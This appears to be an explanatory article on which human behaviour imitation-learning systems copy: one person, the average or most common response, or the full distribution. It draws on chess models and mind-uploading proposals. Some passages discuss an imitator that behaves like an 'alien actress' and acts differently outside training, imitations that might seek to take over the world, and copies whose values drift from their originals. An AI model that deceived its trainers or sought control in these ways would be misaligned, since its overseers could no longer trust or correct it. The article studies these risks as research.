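# Imitating one person, an average human, or the full spread of human responses

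## What it means to imitate a human when humans differ

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how someone else acted. A common alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives rewards for good results. Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a human expert scores the system's behaviour in reinforcement learning but performs the task in imitation learning, where the system is trained to reduce the gap between its actions and the expert's. Imitation learning suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, uses the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Language models also learn by imitation, since they learn from human writing which word tends to come next.

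A demonstrator is a person whose actions the system copies, and there is often more than one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the field as learning from "1...N proficient agents" and call the whole group "the expert". This works as long as the N people agree. If they all stop at a red light, a car can copy any of them. But people often disagree, and then "behave as a human would" is an incomplete instruction until someone chooses an imitation target, meaning the human behaviour that developers train and judge a system to reproduce. This target could be one named person's behaviour, the average or most common response, or the full spread of responses in a population.

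### How a system learns from demonstrations

In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, developers record a demonstrator's actions together with what led up to each one. An algorithm then adjusts a model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. After training, the model acts without the demonstrator by drawing from the probabilities it has learned.

The model has learned a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. A driver's policy at a crossroads might be to turn right with probability 80% and left with probability 20%, changing to 5% and 95% after a radio report of roadworks on the right-hand road. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) lets the policy depend on everything that has happened so far. Much other work lets it depend only on the present situation. This restriction makes the policy easier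 to compute, and it matters when there are several demonstrators.

The stored data never contain the percentages. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also illustrate this with a crossroads, where the algorithm receives the label "turn right" because the driver turned right, but can't learn from that label how often the driver would have gone left. The percentages can only be estimated from many recordings of the same situation or similar ones, and some situations are recorded only once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human chess games and found that most middle-game positions after move 16 appeared only once in their data, each with a single human move. For such positions, a model has to estimate the probabilities of the other moves from similar games.

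A model that acts for itself faces a further difficulty because each action changes what comes next. *Physical AI* notes that a slightly misaligned grasp can lead a robot to a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. Cohen and colleagues also worry that one mistake can completely change what follows, so they compare the whole course of events under the imitator with the course of events under the demonstrator, rather than comparing individual actions.

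### A hundred givers and three targets

In an invented example, a hundred people each receive 100 dollars and may give part of it to a stranger. Forty give nothing, 15 give 20 dollars and 45 give 50. One of the 45 is Ruth. When the experimenters ask her again on other days, she gives 50 dollars on four days in five and nothing on the rest.

| Imitation target | What a perfect imitator gives |
|---|---|
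| One person (Ruth) | 50 on 80% of days, 0 on 20% |
| Mean response | 25.50 every time |
| Modal response | 50 every time |
| Response distribution | 0 in 40% of cases, 20 in 15%, 50 in 45% |

The table has four rows for three targets because "average" has two meanings. The mean response is the arithmetic average. Fifteen gifts of 20 dollars and 45 gifts of 50 dollars total 2,550 dollars, or 25.50 for each of the hundred people, an amount nobody gives. The modal response is the most common one, 50 dollars, although 55 of the hundred do something else. In everyday talk about what "the average person" would do, people switch between the two, which here differ by 24.50 dollars.

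Human responses have a mean only if they are numbers, so there is no mean of "turn left" and "turn right", or of two apologies. The mode (the most common response) and the response distribution (the share of the population that gives each response) can be defined for responses of any kind, but someone must first decide which responses count as the same.

### One person also has a distribution

Ruth gives 50 on most days, but a system that gave 50 every day would be a bad copy of her because it would reproduce only her most common answer. Choosing to imitate one person determines whose behaviour to reproduce, but not how varied that behaviour is.

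In the toy example in Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator works for a travel agency with fussy clients. For each restaurant booking, she sends her colleagues four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Because her clients like variety, she says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or one for each client and feature. She does this by intuition and couldn't write the probabilities down. A client quits when the recommendations so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the set the client wants.

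Suppose an imitator always gave the demonstrator's most common answer. For a client who wants a starred restaurant two times in three, it would recommend one every time. Twelve starred recommendations in a row are about 130 times more likely from a recommender that always picks a starred restaurant than from one that does so two times in three (1.5 multiplied by itself twelve times), and the client leaves. The demonstrator could have made any one of these recommendations, but the imitator recommends starred restaurants too often.

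The last row of the table could therefore describe two different populations. In one, people have fixed habits, and the forty who gave nothing never give anything. In the other, all hundred people are alike, and each gives nothing on 40% of days. Surveying everyone once gives 40, 15 and 45 either way, so the difference doesn't matter when imitating the population's distribution on a single question. It matters a great deal when imitating one person, because the choice of person determines the result in the first population but makes no difference in the second.

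### Drawing a person once or at every step

An imitator of the full spread has to produce one action at a time, so it needs a way to draw from the population. It can pick one person at random and imitate that person throughout (a fixed draw), or pick a new person at random for each action (a stepwise draw).

In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022), the draw is fixed. A hidden variable represents the style of behaviour, and the method draws its value once, before a run begins. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) uses mixture models made up of several component policies. For each new observation, the system draws a component, which then picks the action. This is a stepwise draw, at least when the choice of component depends only on the present observation.

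A fixed draw and stepwise draws give identical results when there is only one question. Now suppose the imitator of the invented givers is asked for two gifts in a row, and assume for simplicity that each person always gives the same amount. Under a fixed draw, the two gifts always match. Under stepwise draws, they match only when both draws pick people who give the same amount, which has a probability of 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.2025, or 38.5%. In the other 61.5% of cases, the imitator gives two different amounts, which nobody in this population does. A later section discusses how much damage this causes in longer tasks.

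Developers can end up with stepwise draws without choosing them. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online proposal for safe AI, suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, and then learning "the policy of the group of humans". *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives a formula for what cloning produces, with unlimited data, if the record doesn't include who was at the keyboard. The probability of an action in a situation is the average of each person's probability of taking it, weighted by the chance that this person is the one acting, given the situation.

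The clone's behavior depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation is only the latest request for money, the weights never change, and the clone makes a new draw each time. If it is the whole history, the earlier actions are evidence about who is acting. After a first gift of 0, all the weight moves to the forty people who give nothing, so the second gift is also 0. A model that predicts perfectly from the full history therefore behaves exactly like a fixed draw, even without an instruction to pick a person. Real models predict imperfectly and have limited memory, so their behavior can fall anywhere between a new draw each time and a fixed draw.

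### Why next-word training aims at the distribution

What a system learns to imitate depends on how its developers score it. Say a model has to guess what each of the hundred people gave. If the penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the gift, the best guess is the mean, 25.50. If the model gets a point for each exact match, the best guess is 50, the most common gift.

A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, is tested differently. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the word the human writer used. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats this as a case of maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable.

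The same penalty can be applied to the givers instead of words, and measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability). A model that assigns the true shares of 40%, 15% and 45% has an average penalty of 1.46 bits per person, the lowest that any set of percentages can achieve. A model that favors the mode, with 98% on 50 dollars and 1% on each of the other amounts, has a very small penalty for 45 people and a very large one for the other 55, so its average is 3.67 bits. Even assigning one third to each amount, which takes no knowledge of the givers, results in an average of only 1.58 bits.

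Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, with unlimited data from many people and a flexible enough model, the best-scoring model is the average of the contributors' distributions. This averages the probabilities of the responses, not the responses themselves. For a hundred people with fixed habits, the model therefore gives the three responses probabilities of 40%, 15% and 45%, and never produces the average response, 25.50.

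Their proof assumes that every contributor is equally likely to supply each example. In ordinary text, people who write more supply more examples, and people who write nothing supply none. Next-word training therefore draws on a population of pages, and any match to a population of people is partly luck. The result also covers only base models. Post-training, the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant, can have a different target. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes one such case, in which the later examples cover a much narrower range of meanings than the original text did, and a model that matches them loses the wider range.

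Researchers often measure the remaining distance between an imitator and its target by KL divergence, the degree to which one probability distribution departs from another. The order matters, because the divergence is large when the first distribution often produces what the second almost never does. An imitator that always gives 50 has a divergence of 1.15 bits from the hundred givers, because 45 of them also give 50. The divergence of the givers from the imitator is infinite, because the other 55 do things it never does. Next-word training reduces the divergence of the human data from the model, so it penalizes a model for leaving out anything people do. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the opposite quantity, the divergence of the imitator from the demonstrator, which penalizes a model for doing what the demonstrator would not.

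Developers can make a model depart from the distribution it learned by changing the temperature, a setting applied when sampling from the trained model. Each probability is raised to the power of one over the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely responses. For the givers, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of giving 0, 20 and 50 from 40%, 15% and 45% to about 42%, 6% and 53%. At 0.1, the imitator almost never gives 20, but it still gives 0 about 24% of the time because the original probabilities of 0 and 50 were so close. It gives 50 virtually every time only when the temperature is near 0.01. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people in the data, although here the winning response has only 45% of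 the votes.

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and different words can express the same answer. If 25 of the 45 generous givers write "50" and the other 20 write "half", the most common written answer is "0", with 40. A model at very low temperature would then answer "0", even though more people gave half than gave nothing.

### What hangs on the choice

The choice of whom to imitate determines what a system does, and it may also affect safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue roughly that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, and so is unlikely to take control of humanity and then let it die out. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction.

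The argument depends on the words "any human". Ruth is a human, and so is the person picked in a fixed draw. A system that gives 25.50 matches none of the hundred people, and one that switches between people at every step may not act like any of them for long. The full distribution also includes the "very few".

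## The case for imitating one person

The most ambitious case for imitating one person comes from mind uploading, which means scanning someone's brain in enough detail to run a working copy, or emulation, on a computer. Nobody can do this yet. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay from 2025, proposes using imitation learning to reach much the same result. Its author looks for any case in which a more intelligent agent would reliably look after a less intelligent one, and finds one in a fast emulation that is fond of the person it was copied from. The author hypothesizes that there are essentially no other cases.

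### Would a copy care about its original?

The essay splits this hypothesis into claims about whether copying a person is enough and claims about whether anything else would work.

Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original. The author is confident that such an emulation, if it gained control of everything, would still keep its original alive and try to improve her life. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation could serve its original's wishes almost perfectly. The author thinks this is roughly true of some people and false of others, since no law of nature forces anyone to cooperate with a copy of themselves.

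Weak upload necessity is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent that is aligned with a typical person, meaning that it wants what she wants, except around an emulation of her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one alternative, in which an AI system works out a person's preferences while acting on her behalf. But to know what she would want across a huge range of tasks, the system needs an increasingly accurate model of her, and the author expects a successful system to end up with a full emulation. Strong upload necessity is the claim that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation. The author calls this a very strong claim but finds it reasonably plausible.

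One commenter objected that any powerful goal-seeking program would accurately model the people it dealt with, whether or not it was on their side. The author answered that having a model of a person differs from putting that model at the core of one's decisions. That seems right, but it makes the necessity claim harder to test, because finding an accurate model of Ruth inside a system wouldn't show that the system was acting for her.

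These claims leave no role for the average person. The author doesn't believe in "human values" apart from the values of individuals, and favors aligning one AI system with one person. Another commenter suggested training a single network to imitate everybody. The author replied that a simulation of all humans has no values until someone adds a voting mechanism and rules for how the simulated people interact, and that the resulting values would depend on arbitrary choices about both.

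One possible exception in the essay is a completely selfless altruist, who might be aligned with like-minded altruists without being a copy of them.

### Training on a person's brain activity

The author disagrees with Cohen and Hutter about today's methods and suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks is not safe by default, because predicting a person may be harder than acting like one. A program that works like Ruth can produce a gift by running once. But to score well in training, it has to give the probability of each possible gift, and a program that could only simulate her would have to run many times and count the results. This becomes hopeless for a long series of actions, because almost none of the runs would match what she has done so far. Training might therefore favour something smarter than Ruth that reasons about her from the outside. The essay compares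 such a system to an alien actress playing a human part, an image from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The actress could play Ruth perfectly in training and act quite differently in a new situation.

The essay's remedy is to make the prediction easier. If the imitator has enough data to predict Ruth's next action with near certainty, one run of a simulation gives the answer and a more capable predictor would do no better. The author would therefore supply Ruth's neural and other biometric data along with the record of her actions, and calls this method biometric feature conditioning.

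A brain recording made just before an action may show that the person has already chosen it, so an imitator could score well by reading off the choice. To prevent this, the author would lengthen the delay between recording and action as training goes on, so that the imitator has to work out the decision itself. The author also wants to train from scratch rather than from a large existing model, so that a failed copy probably wouldn't start off much smarter than the person.

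According to a note the author added later, the biggest obstacle is the outside world's influence on Ruth. If her next action depends on a phone call that the recordings don't reveal, the imitator has to predict both the call and her response. Training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and the author doesn't know how hard that would be to arrange.

### Practical advantages of a single target

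Other reasons for choosing one person apply even without brain recordings, and one is coherence. Ruth may give 50 dollars on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she remembers what she did on Monday, and if she made a promise, she knows it was hers. A record of her actions also avoids the problem of unlabelled contributors, because every action in it is hers.

An imitator of Ruth can also ask her when it is uncertain. *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a system that estimates, before each action, how much it would learn from seeing a human make the choice. If the estimate is above a threshold, the human chooses. Ruth's answer is a sample of the behaviour the system has to reproduce, whereas one person's answer reveals little about how many others in a population would have answered differently. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem, covered in a later section, also concerns a single demonstrator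 whom the imitator can consult.

People can also vet an individual before anyone copies her, by looking at how she has treated others and whether she keeps her word. Vetting matters because the sufficiency claims only concern an emulation's attitude to its original. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads would not be aligned with humans in general, or with one another, because humans aren't either. One commenter on the 2025 essay recalled a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, an attitude that a perfect copy of him would share.

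The 2025 essay proposes selecting the first few groups of uploads for philosophical competence. A critic replied that such people are much more likely than others to be atheists, so many people would oppose the choice as unrepresentative. Vetting can exclude some dangerous people, but it doesn't settle who does the vetting.

Finally, developers can put the copy and the original in the same situations and compare what they do. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in chess.

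### Evidence from chess

Online chess sites record every move and give each player a rating. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to train nine models called Maia, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each model learned from 12 million games to predict the next human move. The models matched between 46% and 53% of moves, and each did best on players rated close to its own band. Stockfish, a leading chess program built to win, matched at most 41%. The Maia models copy groups, since each one estimates the most common move (the modal response) among players of a certain strength in a given position.

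The next step was to copy individuals. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, a study whose final version appeared in 2022, took the Maia model for the top band and continued training it on one player's games at a time. They did this for 400 players, each with at least 20,000 games. The personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best group model did. The gain depended heavily on how many games a player had supplied:

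| Player's games | Moves matched by nearest group model | Moves matched by personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the model worse, probably because it learned accidents of those games as if they were habits.

A gain of 4 or 5 points is enough to identify people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by an unnamed player, ran all 400 personal models on them and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. The rate fell to 55% when they left out each side's first 15 moves, so some of the success came from favourite openings.

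A small advantage adds up over many moves. A hundred games contain roughly 4,000 moves by the player. If the right model matches 55% of them and a wrong one matches 50%, their totals are 2,200 and 2,000. Luck typically shifts each total by only about 30. McIlroy-Young and colleagues derive a cautious guarantee, assuming that successes on different moves are independent. The right model matches the most moves with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of moves exceeds (24/ε²)(ln n + ln(1/δ)), where n is the number of candidates and ε is the right model's proportional advantage. For 400 candidates, an advantage of 10% and 90% confidence, the guarantee requires about 20,000 moves. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 1,700 moves.

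However, telling Ruth apart from 399 other people is much easier than behaving like her. The personal models still missed more than 40% of moves. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because people don't always make the same choice in the same position. Ruth gives her usual 50 dollars on 80% of days, so a perfect copy that drew its gifts independently would match her on 68% of days (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Counting matches would therefore favor an imitator that always gave 50 dollars, which would match her on 80% of days despite being a worse copy.

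Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried a different test on 16 famous players, including Fischer and Kasparov. They reduced each move, with the positions before and after it, to a point on a map divided into 225 squares. They then scored the difference between two sets of moves by how often each set landed in each square, with 0 meaning identical. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101, so each player was recognisably consistent.

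The copies did less well. After personal training, they differed from their originals by 0.141 on average, more than the gap between the two most similar players. Sogliuzzo and colleagues had the copies always play their most likely move, which probably increased the difference, for the same reason that always giving 50 is a bad imitation of Ruth. Letting the copies search a limited number of moves ahead reduced the difference to 0.101 but also cut the share of matched moves from 45.5% to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search and the map may have smoothed out differences, so the lower figure may not mean a closer copy.

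Personal training barely helped with matching moves either, raising the average match rate from 45.0% to 45.5%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also not seen their usual gains with grandmasters. They suspect that the strongest players choose near-optimal moves so often that programs built to win already predict them well. The best evidence that a model can learn to imitate an individual therefore comes from ordinary players with very long records.

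### How much data a copy needs

Most people haven't left such a record. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 chess games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, the site that supplied the games, have played that many. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which is also about imitating chess players, gives the same 5,000-game threshold for the earlier personal models.

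Maia4All needs about 20 games from a new player. It first learns the habits of many "prototype" players who have long records. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves look most similar. The system combines their descriptions into an initial estimate of how the newcomer plays, then adjusts it to fit the newcomer's own games. With 20 games, the share of matched moves rose from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the earlier method achieved with 5,000 games. The matching network also identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

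This answers the objection about data well, but most of Maia4All's copy of a newcomer comes from other people. If the newcomer has a habit that none of the prototypes share, Maia4All might need far more than 20 games to pick it up. *Amadeus* (2026) goes further in separating what is particular to one player from what players have in common. In one of its two methods, the system learns only a list of 128 numbers for each player, which it feeds into a model of players in general. That may be enough to capture a chess style, but it falls far short of emulating the person.

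It also conflicts with the uploading proposal, which calls for training the imitator from scratch. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' personal models did significantly worse when they started from random settings than when they started from Maia. The proposal relies on brain data to make up the difference, since each recorded action would come with far more information about how the person arrived at it. The essay does not estimate how many hours of recording that would take.

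Language models offer an easier way to imitate one person. One commenter on the essay is in a group that makes approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long prompt about each person, and reports surprisingly good results. The essay's author expects such copies to generalise badly to new situations, and expects prompting to generalise worse than further training. A later section covers how well language models simulate individual survey respondents.

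### Drift

Even a good copy of Ruth may not stay accurate. If developers freeze it, it won't change as Ruth does. If it keeps learning, it will have experiences Ruth never had, and its values may move away from hers.

In chess, the first kind of drift is slow. McIlroy-Young and colleagues set aside the final month of games and found that their personal models did about as well on it as on earlier games. Over longer periods drift was more of a concern, so Tang and colleagues used only one year of games for their prototypes, to balance the need for plenty of data against the risk that a player's strength and style had changed.

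Values are harder to measure. One commenter on the uploading essay felt sure that their own values had changed within ten years, and expected a copy running much faster to diverge quickly. The author replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The commenter attributed about 70% of that endorsement to the near-tautology that people value what they now value, and only 10% to real agreement between past and present selves.

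Developers could keep updating the copy from the original. Another commenter suggested having an AI system model the whole world, including Ruth, and then extracting the part that represents her, so that the copy would change as she did. The essay's author thought this technically harder than plain imitation. Any such correction would also be difficult if the copy ran much faster than a human. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through ten years in less than four days, and Ruth would hardly change in that time.

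The author largely accepts the objection and expects that, without countermeasures, an emulation would drift and its near-perfect alignment would decay into the weaker kind, in which it still cares somewhat about its original. That might be enough to keep Ruth alive, but not for someone who wanted the copy to make decisions on their behalf for decades.

### Extreme circumstances

Even a copy that never drifted could be dangerous if the person it imitated would be. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to online debates about AI safety, shared another commenter's concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. He asked what would happen if an imitation realised that its memories were made up, and whether imitations in charge of other imitations might develop ambitions to take over the world.

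The proposal's author thought these questions were worth asking but minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI. If the humans in the training data were well adjusted, he didn't expect everyone to die, however strange things became for their imitations. He suggested asking whether the real humans would try to take over the world when the system called on them to choose an action.

That test is sensible where the real humans can be put in the same position, which often they can't. Experimenters could tell Ruth that she was a computer program with power over millions of people, but she would have good reason not to believe them. Her behaviour would be poor evidence of how a copy of her would behave if it really were such a program. Vetting has the same limit, since it relies on situations in which other people have seen her.

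Some of the extremes are avoidable. The uploading essay mentions running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane, which its author thinks any competent scheme would avoid. It is harder to avoid giving the copy power if it is meant to do important work. One commenter considered carefully selected uploads somewhat acceptable but still found the plan a lot scarier than a long pause in AI development, partly because power corrupts.

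### Shared blind spots

A developer with one good copy of a person can run thousands of instances of it, which will all tend to make the same mistakes. Mistakes are personal, as the chess models illustrate. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players from their serious errors alone, the success rate rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. A model that copies a person more closely therefore also reproduces more of her characteristic errors.

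If a thousand copies of Ruth checked one another's work, they would catch slips, because Ruth doesn't slip in the same place every time, but they would miss anything she always overlooks. An opponent who found a trap she never sees could use it against all thousand copies. The later section on safety covers how much this adds to the risk of disaster.

The uploading essay's author would emulate more than ten people once the technology had been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. People with different blind spots could notice what the others missed, and if some were dangerous, the rest could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Each emulation would still copy one person. But the group would need some way to settle disagreements, and the author had called any such arrangement arbitrary when rejecting a single simulation of humanity. The author would let the emulations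 work it out among themselves.

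## The case for imitating the average or most common response

On many questions, a group's vote gives a better answer than most of the voters would have given alone, because people's mistakes are partly random. A tired chess player overlooks a move she would have seen the day before, and another player slips in a different position. A faithful copy of either player would slip as often as the original. An imitator of the most common move among many players (the modal response) would avoid most of these slips.

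### How pooling removes noise

In a game, always playing the most common move avoids the mistakes that players make separately, but it repeats any mistake that most of them share. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in a position. Copying a random player gives the right move 60% of the time, while playing the most common move gives it every time. If instead 60% fall for the same trap and 40% find the right move, copying a random player still works 40% of the time, but playing the most common move always fails.

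The most common answer is right whenever the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong one, even if most people get it wrong. If 30% of players find the right move and the other 70% split evenly among seven bad ones, the right move wins with 30% of the vote to 10% for each bad move.

The mean response can reduce noise in numbers in a similar way. Say a hundred people estimate the length of a table, and each is typically 10 centimetres out in a random direction. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the mean of the hundred estimates is only about 1 centimetre out. But if everyone also tends to overestimate by 5 centimetres, the mean will be about 5 centimetres too high, however many people take part.

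The Maia chess models illustrate both effects. Each one plays better than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the lowest-rated model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out their individual mistakes. But the models also make a lot of human-like blunders. When a human makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

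### Why copying the distribution isn't enough

A model that predicts human actions learns a probability for each one, so the benefit of pooling depends on how developers use those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues worked out how in *Transcendence*. The title is their term for a model outperforming all the people who produced its training data, whom they call experts regardless of skill.

A perfect learner matches the average of the experts' probabilities, called the mixture of experts. Each action also earns a reward, such as the chance of then winning the game.

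Sampling from this mixture unchanged, at a temperature of 1, never beats the best expert (Proposition 1). It amounts to picking an expert at random and doing what that expert would do, so its expected reward is the mean of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three players find the right move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, sampling from the mixture produces it 60% of the time.

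Always taking the mixture's most probable action amounts to following the experts' vote. According to Proposition 2, if this would beat the best expert, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. If it wouldn't, no such threshold exists.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the most common action is the best one in two cases. One involves a single expert who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. At a low temperature, an imitator nearly always picks her most common action and so avoids her random mistakes. An imitator that always gave Ruth's usual 50 dollars was a bad copy of her, but the same method can produce a chess player who is better than the one it imitates.

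In the other case, each expert knows one area and guesses elsewhere. Suppose ten experts, each with a different area, answer four-option questions. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine choose each option 25% of the time. A model that imitates this mixture gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%. At low temperature the model picks the most likely answer, so it is always right, while each expert, tested equally on all ten areas, is right only 32.5% of the time.

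### Chess models that outplayed their data

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without seeing a board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

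At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1000 model nearer 1450. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 or 500 points higher should score over 90%, so the 1000 model would win most of its games against even the strongest players in its data. At a temperature of 1, neither model rose above its limit, as Proposition 1 predicts.

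Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. In 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish's lowest level, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably well most of the time but blunder at key moments.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those players' mistakes were not varied enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that the same does not hold for players rated 1500 and 2000. To check, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety in the data from players rated up to 1000 and the least in the data from players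 rated up to 1500.

This supports their explanation only weakly. There were only three models, and the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames, while many blunders happen in between. The measure also captures how much players differ overall, but voting helps when wrong moves are more scattered than right ones. Players who split evenly between two good openings count as varied, although voting between those openings wouldn't improve play.

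### Pooling expertise

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied whether a model can combine what different people know, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about them, and trained language models on the experts' writing.

The first experiment tested noise removal. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, because the experts' correct answers agreed while their errors were spread across different wrong answers. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

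Real people often share misconceptions, and then voting fails. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, an effect they call skill selection. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes every expert is equally likely to supply the action in every situation.

For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about each field, a model trained on their writing and sampled at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model, still at a temperature of 1, scores 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and beats them both.

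In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough specialists, even though each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the specialists kept more strictly to their own subjects.

Questions that no expert could answer were harder. They required two facts, such as who someone's employer is and where that employer was born, and no single expert knew both. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple rule that guessed based on which answers were common. It got over 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step.

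### Better answers, weaker guarantees

All this is a strong argument for pooling responses if you want good answers. A patient would rather have the diagnosis most doctors reach than one from a randomly chosen doctor on a bad day.

An imitator can be more capable than the people it copies, as Zhang and colleagues' 1000 model is, so we can't assume it will be safe because its capabilities are limited to theirs. Proposition 1 guarantees that limit only when sampling is unchanged and contributions are equal, and anyone running the model can change the temperature after training. Skill selection can also take an imitator past the limit, even if nobody changes the temperature.

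Zhang and colleagues caution that their results come only from removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. That limits the worry, but removing errors can make a large difference in long tasks. If a plan has 20 steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, she completes the whole plan about 12% of the time. An imitator that pooled many such people and avoided all their separate errors would complete it every time, even with no new ideas.

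Choosing the most common response also removes rare bad behaviour. If 1% of people would do something terrible in some situation, an imitator that takes the most common action never does it in that situation. Pooling responses in this way can therefore make an imitator both more capable and more conventional.

### How preference training pools people

Many assistants learn from people's preferences as well as their writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The raters' choices show what people approve of, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

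Under the usual reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the score. If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly, and the larger the gap, the more often they should choose the higher-scoring answer. The formula has no variable for the rater, so it represents two people with opposite views the same way as one person who can't decide.

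Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree in this way, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives, and it is based on an 18th-century voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score.

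Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

### A vote in which the majority loses

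*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table counts how many people prefer each colour to each of the others.

| | Preferred to red | Preferred to blue | Preferred to green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
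| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three out of five people like blue best, and it beats every other colour in a direct vote, but red has the highest total.

The reward model can't represent these votes accurately with one score per colour. If blue scored higher than red, the formula would predict that blue beats green more often than red does, but everyone prefers red to green and only three prefer blue to green. The best-fitting scores are a compromise that predicts red beats blue about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

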